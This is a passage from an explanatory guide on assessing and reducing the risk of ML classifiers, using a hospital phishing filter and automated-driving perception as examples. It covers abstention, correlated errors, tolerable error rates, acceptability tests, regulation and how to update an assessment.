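These ranges allow all six possible rankings. Bulk phishing ranks first and targeted phishing last if there is one targeted campaign a year and the chance of death is 1 in 100,000. With twenty targeted campaigns a year and the same chance of death, targeted phishing ranks first, even if bulk phishing costs as much as its high estimate.

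If the estimates for phishing are right, urgent mail ranks first whenever the chance of a death is above about 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need more than 80 years without such a death to show that the chance is lower. But its doctors could review last year's delayed messages and judge how many came close to harming someone. If several did, urgent mail should probably rank first, whatever its RPN.

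## Reducing the risk and deciding what is acceptable

Once the hospital has ranked the classifier's possible failures, it has to decide what to do about them and how much risk to accept. A safeguard lowers one of the quantities in the earlier calculations but usually makes something else worse.

| Safeguard | What it lowers | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding unsure decisions | Share of inputs decided wrongly ($m$) | Delays and staff time |
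| Human review of quarantined mail | Chance that a false positive does harm ($h$) | Phishing that the reviewer releases |
| Second classifier | Share of phishing missed ($m$) | False positives |
| Limits on queries | Attackers' success rate ($s$) | Service for honest users who send many queries |
| Milder response to a flag | Size of the loss from a false positive ($L$) | Harm from phishing that staff can still read |

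### Withholding a decision

A classifier can pass uncertain cases to a person, which researchers call abstention or selective classification. Suppose reading a message takes a dollar's worth of the technician's time and he always judges it correctly. If the message has a probability $p$ of being phishing, delivering it costs $150p$ dollars on average and quarantining it costs $5(1-p)$. Reading it is cheapest when both amounts exceed $1, which is when $p$ is between about 0.7% and 80%. The range is narrower if the technician makes mistakes.

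Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, measured the trade-off between reducing errors and withholding decisions on several tasks. One task was to recognise attacks in network traffic, including three kinds that the researchers had left out of the training data. The classifier misclassified 12.33% of the test data. The researchers then withheld its decision whenever its score was low or a separate check flagged the input as unfamiliar. Errors fell to 2.25%, but the system withheld 24.45% of its decisions, and nearly three in five of those would have been correct.

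The check for unfamiliar inputs can withhold far fewer correct decisions. On data about air and oil leaks in a control system, it cut one classifier's errors from 12.57% to 0.13%, and over 99% of the decisions it withheld would have been wrong. Withholding every network decision with a score below a fixed threshold of 0.8 worked less well. It removed almost no errors from one classifier and withheld 62% of another's decisions. A hospital should therefore set the threshold from its own filter's scores.

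### Whether confidence scores reveal errors

A classifier that abstains when its confidence score is low avoids an error only if the wrong answer has a low score. The score is usually the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared this simple score with published methods from several research fields, using blurred pictures, unfamiliar subtypes and other realistic difficulties. None of those methods beat it across the whole range.

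Jaeger and colleagues also found that storing the simple score as a 32-bit number, as computers normally do, rounds many high scores to exactly 1, so a confident error can tie with a confident correct answer. With 64-bit numbers, a measure of how often correct answers outrank errors rose from 86% to 95% on one set of images.

Newer work hasn't overturned the main result. *ShiftGuard* (2026) cites large comparisons in which simple scores remain hard to outperform when the classifier is well trained. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a comparison on medical images in which no single score was best in every setting.

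A second signal can help detect unusual images that the simple score misses. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that the simple score reduces hundreds of measurements inside the network to one number, so an image can be unusual in many ways without lowering it. The paper's method compares the network's measurements for each image with those for training images in the predicted category, then combines the result with the simple score. The combination matched or beat the simple score alone in 382 of 385 tests. The improvement was small where the simple score already worked well, and largest for weaker classifiers and naturally unusual pictures.

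Confidence is least reliable when the inputs have changed a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. As the distortion increased, the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero. For the most overconfident models, withholding them reduced accuracy, because they were right more often than the rest. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15% and the models were still overconfident. Real clouds may differ from simulated ones, and the study trained only a small final layer of each classifier. But the problem is general, because nothing in particular makes a network give a low confidence score to an input unlike any it has seen.

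Some methods set a threshold so that the error rate among accepted decisions stays below a limit with, say, 95% confidence. They use the same kind of interval as the hospital's test on 500 messages. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. For example, if the filter gives a QR-code message a score of 0.002, it will deliver the message without human review.

### Asking a person

People also miss many of a machine's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of language models that assesses videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts whether they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, or 44% overall. They also rejected 10% of the correct assessments.

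Suppose the hospital's technician did equally well with the quarantine. Of the 100 legitimate messages there each day, he would release 51. He would also release 49 of the 490 phishing messages, almost five times as many as the filter misses. At the hospital's average costs, he would prevent $255 of harm a day and cause about $7,350.

A technician can look up the address behind a link, so he should do better than an expert judging a video. But at a 51% catch rate, his review would do more good than harm only if he wrongly released no more than one or two of the 490 phishing messages a day. He might manage that by phoning the supposed sender on a known number before releasing any message. The review must also come before anyone acts on the flag, and the school gun alert was weak on this point.

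### Milder responses and limits on queries

The hospital can reduce the harm from a false positive without making the filter more accurate. Suppose its mail server can deliver a suspicious message with a warning and with the links disabled. A doctor can still read a laboratory result, so the average cost of a false positive falls from $5 to $1. Some staff will still fall for real phishing, at an average cost of $15 a message instead of $150. The expected costs are then:

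| Response | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Deliver normally | $150p$ |
| Deliver with a warning | $15p + (1-p)$ |
| Quarantine | $5(1-p)$ |

Normal delivery is cheapest when $p$ is below about 0.7%, a warning is cheapest between there and 21%, and quarantine is cheapest above 21%. The warning avoids an all-or-nothing choice on doubtful messages, but it will work less well if staff see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

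Limits on queries matter only for attackers who need to practise on the hospital's own filter. On the car industry's points scale, an outsider who sends trial messages might need a week (1 point) and some proficiency (3), with no points for the other factors. The total is 4, so the attack's feasibility is high. If the mail server blocks senders of nearly identical messages, the search might take four months (17) with only moderate opportunity (4). The total then rises to 24 and the feasibility falls to low. The block doesn't affect the thief who owns a copy of the filter, so his total stays at 8.

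### Why two filters may not be much better than one

Suppose the hospital adds a second filter, which also misses 2% of phishing, and quarantines whatever either filter flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of phishing, or one message every five days.

But suppose 1% of phishing is unlike anything in either filter's training examples, so that both always miss it. The rest of each filter's misses come from the other 99%. If those are independent, the two filters together miss

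$$0.01 + 0.99\left(\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right)^2 \approx 1.01\%,$$

or about five messages a day. Nobody could tell these cases apart from the miss rate of each filter alone.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines a measure called redundancy effectiveness for programs that vote on an answer. It is the improvement a system achieves divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. In the hospital example, the second filter lowers the miss rate by 0.99 percentage points, compared with 1.96 if the filters failed independently, so its redundancy effectiveness is about 50%.

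The second filter also produces false positives. If it wrongly flags another 0.1% of legitimate mail, the number of legitimate messages in quarantine doubles to about 200 a day. It then saves about $271,000 a year in missed phishing and costs about $182,000 a year in delayed mail, before counting its price or any deaths. Someone who assumed the two filters were independent would have expected it to save $537,000.

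The hospital can check for shared weaknesses by running both filters on the same 500 phishing messages. If the filters failed independently, they would both miss at least one of the same messages in only about one test in five. Four or five shared misses would be strong evidence of a common weakness.

Experiments have found that different models share many errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) tested committees of up to five neural networks on simple images. The committees performed far worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent, even when the networks were trained to err independently or given data from different simulated sensors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models also share many errors, especially accurate models and those from the same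 developer. If a hospital replaced both filters with more accurate ones, the new filters might therefore have more of their remaining errors in common.

Some engineers are more optimistic about sensors that work in different ways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) claims that certain pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. Independence matters because testing the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. If two systems err independently and each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

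A camera and a radar have different weaknesses, so their errors are probably less correlated than those of two cameras. But even a small correlation would invalidate the calculation. If one in 1,000 of the camera's failures had a cause that also disabled the radar, both would fail together about once in 32 million hours. Engineers would need good evidence that such causes are extremely rare, and collecting it could take nearly as much driving as they hoped to avoid.

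### From tolerable harm to a permitted error rate

An assessor can also start with the amount of harm an organisation will tolerate and work out how many errors the classifier may make. If the hospital will accept 30 losses a year from bulk phishing, and 3% of missed messages lead to a loss, the filter may miss 1,000 of the year's 182,500 phishing messages, or about 0.55%. By the 3/n rule, the filter would have to catch all of about 550 phishing messages in a test to show that it meets this limit.

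For a car, there are more steps between an error and a crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) treats the tolerable crash rate as a budget and divides it among dangerous situations. For each situation, it multiplies how often the situation arises, how likely the detector is to make a dangerous series of errors in it, and how likely such a series is to end in a crash.

They work through the case of a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h in a small city. Its laser sensor scans the road ten times a second. In the worst case, a crash follows if the car stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five scans. The software that tracks other vehicles keeps track of the stopped one until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so it takes at least 14 misses to cause a crash. The approach lasts up to 55 scans. If the misses are independent and each has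 probability $p$, the chance of at least 14 is

$$\sum_{k=14}^{55}\binom{55}{k}p^k(1-p)^{55-k}.$$

In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues added a margin for sampling error, which raised the rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. With these rates, the formula gives about one dangerous approach in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and one in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting the two results by how common each kind of scene is gives an overall figure of about one in 10,000.

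Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of this estimate, although the detector did slightly better in them. The margin is so large only because the test included just 67 crowded scenes. Testing a few hundred more might lower the estimated risk considerably without any change to the detector.

The final crash probability is 0.00000022 per scan. At ten scans a second, that amounts to a crash about every 126 hours, so anyone who compares such a figure with a safety target has to check that both use the same unit. Salay and colleagues chose cautious assumptions, including a stopped vehicle at every junction, so the true rate should be much lower.

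The same formula can convert a target crash rate into a maximum miss rate for the detector. Suppose the target is at most one such crash in a million hours, and the car makes 80 approaches an hour. Then at most one approach in 80 million can be dangerous, and the detector can miss the vehicle in at most about 3.8% of scans.

That looks easy to achieve only because the formula assumes that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues doubt for unusual vehicles. If the detector persistently misses one stopped vehicle in 10,000, the car will crash at about 8,000 times its permitted rate, even though the detector's average miss rate will rise by only about 0.01 percentage points. Engineers therefore need a separate limit on how many vehicles the detector misses persistently.

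### Four tests of acceptability

These calculations take the tolerable amount of harm as given. Different ways of choosing that amount can give different answers for the same filter. Suppose again that one in 1,000 delayed urgent messages leads to a death, so the filter causes about 0.37 deaths a year.

The simplest test is a fixed limit. If the hospital allows one expected death in 20 years, the filter's risk is about seven times the limit. People can check a limit easily and can't argue it away after seeing the results. The main objection is that it ignores the cost of further safety. A filter that causes one death in 21 years passes, even if a $100 change would prevent that death.

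British safety law instead requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. An organisation must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (2001) combines this test with limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

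Suppose a round-the-clock review team would cost the hospital $400,000 a year and get 80% of the delayed urgent messages to doctors in time. If a life is valued at $10 million, the team would prevent about $3.1 million of harm a year, so the hospital should hire it. If only one delayed message in 100,000 led to a death, the benefit would be $175,000 a year and the cost would be more than twice the benefit. Whether that is grossly disproportionate is a matter of opinion, and the main objection to the test is that the organisation paying for the safeguard is often the first to judge.

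A new system can also be acceptable if it does no more harm than the present practice. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving was stricter in 2017, holding that licensing such cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Comparing a system with the present practice avoids rejecting an imperfect system in favour of something worse. But the present practice may itself be unacceptable, and a system that reduces total harm can still harm people who were not at risk before. The hospital's filter, for example, prevents thousands of thefts a year compared with having no filter, but it also creates a new risk to patients.

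The remaining test weighs benefits against risks. Without a filter, all 182,500 phishing messages would arrive each year and cost $150 each. The filter prevents about $26.8 million of that loss and causes about $3.8 million of harm through delayed mail, so it easily passes this test. The earlier objection to adding up costs applies here too, since the hospital gains and the patients bear the risk. The organisation that wants to use a system also tends to estimate the benefits itself.

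The hospital would be sensible to set a limit on the risk to patients, then reduce the risk as far below that limit as is practicable, so that savings from fewer stolen passwords can't justify any number of deaths.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires them to identify and estimate known and foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible and test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't define acceptable risk or set the thresholds.

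Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. The Article sets no minimum accuracy or robust accuracy, which is understandable because the law covers so many uses, and a figure suitable for sorting job applications would make little sense for identifying faces.

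These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. The hospital's phishing filter probably isn't high-risk, so the hospital would be following these Articles by choice.

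ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements the car safety standards on faulty parts and on systems that cause harm without a fault. Engineers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from the safety of the whole vehicle, justify their choice of data, gather evidence that the component meets its requirements, and monitor it after release. The document doesn't set a permitted miss rate for pedestrians, so engineers have to derive one, for instance by the method of Salay and colleagues, and defend their assumptions.

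Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971 (2019), which requires them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must try safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and then information for users. If a risk is still too high and no further measure is practicable, they may weigh it against the device's medical benefits. AAMI 34971 (2023), a guide to applying the standard to machine learning, covers additional hazards such as unrepresentative data and users who trust the output too much. Both documents leave the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer.

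An assessor who claims to have followed any of these rules should therefore be able to show which limit the organisation chose, who chose it and why.

### Updating the assessment

An assessment goes out of date as the inputs and the classifier change. Suppose that a year after the original test, the hospital's staff spend about 220 hours checking a random 40,000 messages and find 200 phishing messages. The filter missed nine of them, or 4.5%. If its miss rate were still 2%, nine or more misses would occur in only about 1 in 50 such checks.

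Seven of the nine missed messages had their only link in a QR code. The sample contained ten such messages, so the filter missed 70% of them, with a 95% interval of 35% to 93%. It missed two of the other 190. The original 500 messages included none with QR codes, so the hospital can still use that test for ordinary phishing. Combining that test with the other 190 messages gives 12 misses in 690, or 1.7%.

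The worksheet now needs a separate line for QR codes:

| Kind of phishing | Messages a year | Miss rate | Missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a QR code | 9,125 | 70% | about 6,390 |
| Other bulk phishing | 173,375 | 1.7% | about 3,020 |

If 3% of the missed messages still lead to a loss, the hospital should expect about 280 losses a year instead of 110, costing $1.4 million instead of $547,500. The occurrence rating for missed phishing doesn't change, because ten misses a day already had the top rating of 10. The risk priority number and the "high" rating in the matrix therefore stay the same too. A hospital that tracked only its ratings would not notice that the risk had more than doubled.

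The vendor then retrains the filter on QR-code messages. The hospital should test the new version on ordinary phishing and legitimate mail as well, using messages the vendor hasn't seen. Suppose the filter now misses only 2% of QR-code phishing and performs as before on other phishing. But it quarantines 0.15% of legitimate mail instead of 0.1%, because it mistakes some parking permits and appointment letters with QR codes for phishing. The update prevents about $930,000 of phishing losses a year and adds about 50 wrongly quarantined messages a day. At $5 each, these messages cost only $91,000 a year. If one delayed urgent message in 1,000 leads to a death, they cost $1.9 million a year, and the hospital would be better off with the old version. The two versions are about equal when the chance that a delayed urgent message leads to a death is one in 2,200.

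The hospital can learn a lot about that chance from a single incident. Suppose it considers two rates equally plausible, one death per 1,000 delayed urgent messages and one per 100,000. With 365 such messages a year under the old version, the chance of at least one death in a year is 31% at the higher rate and 0.4% at the lower. If somebody traces a death to a delayed message in the first year, the hospital should be about 99% confident in the higher rate. A year without a death should lower its confidence in that rate only from 50% to 41%.
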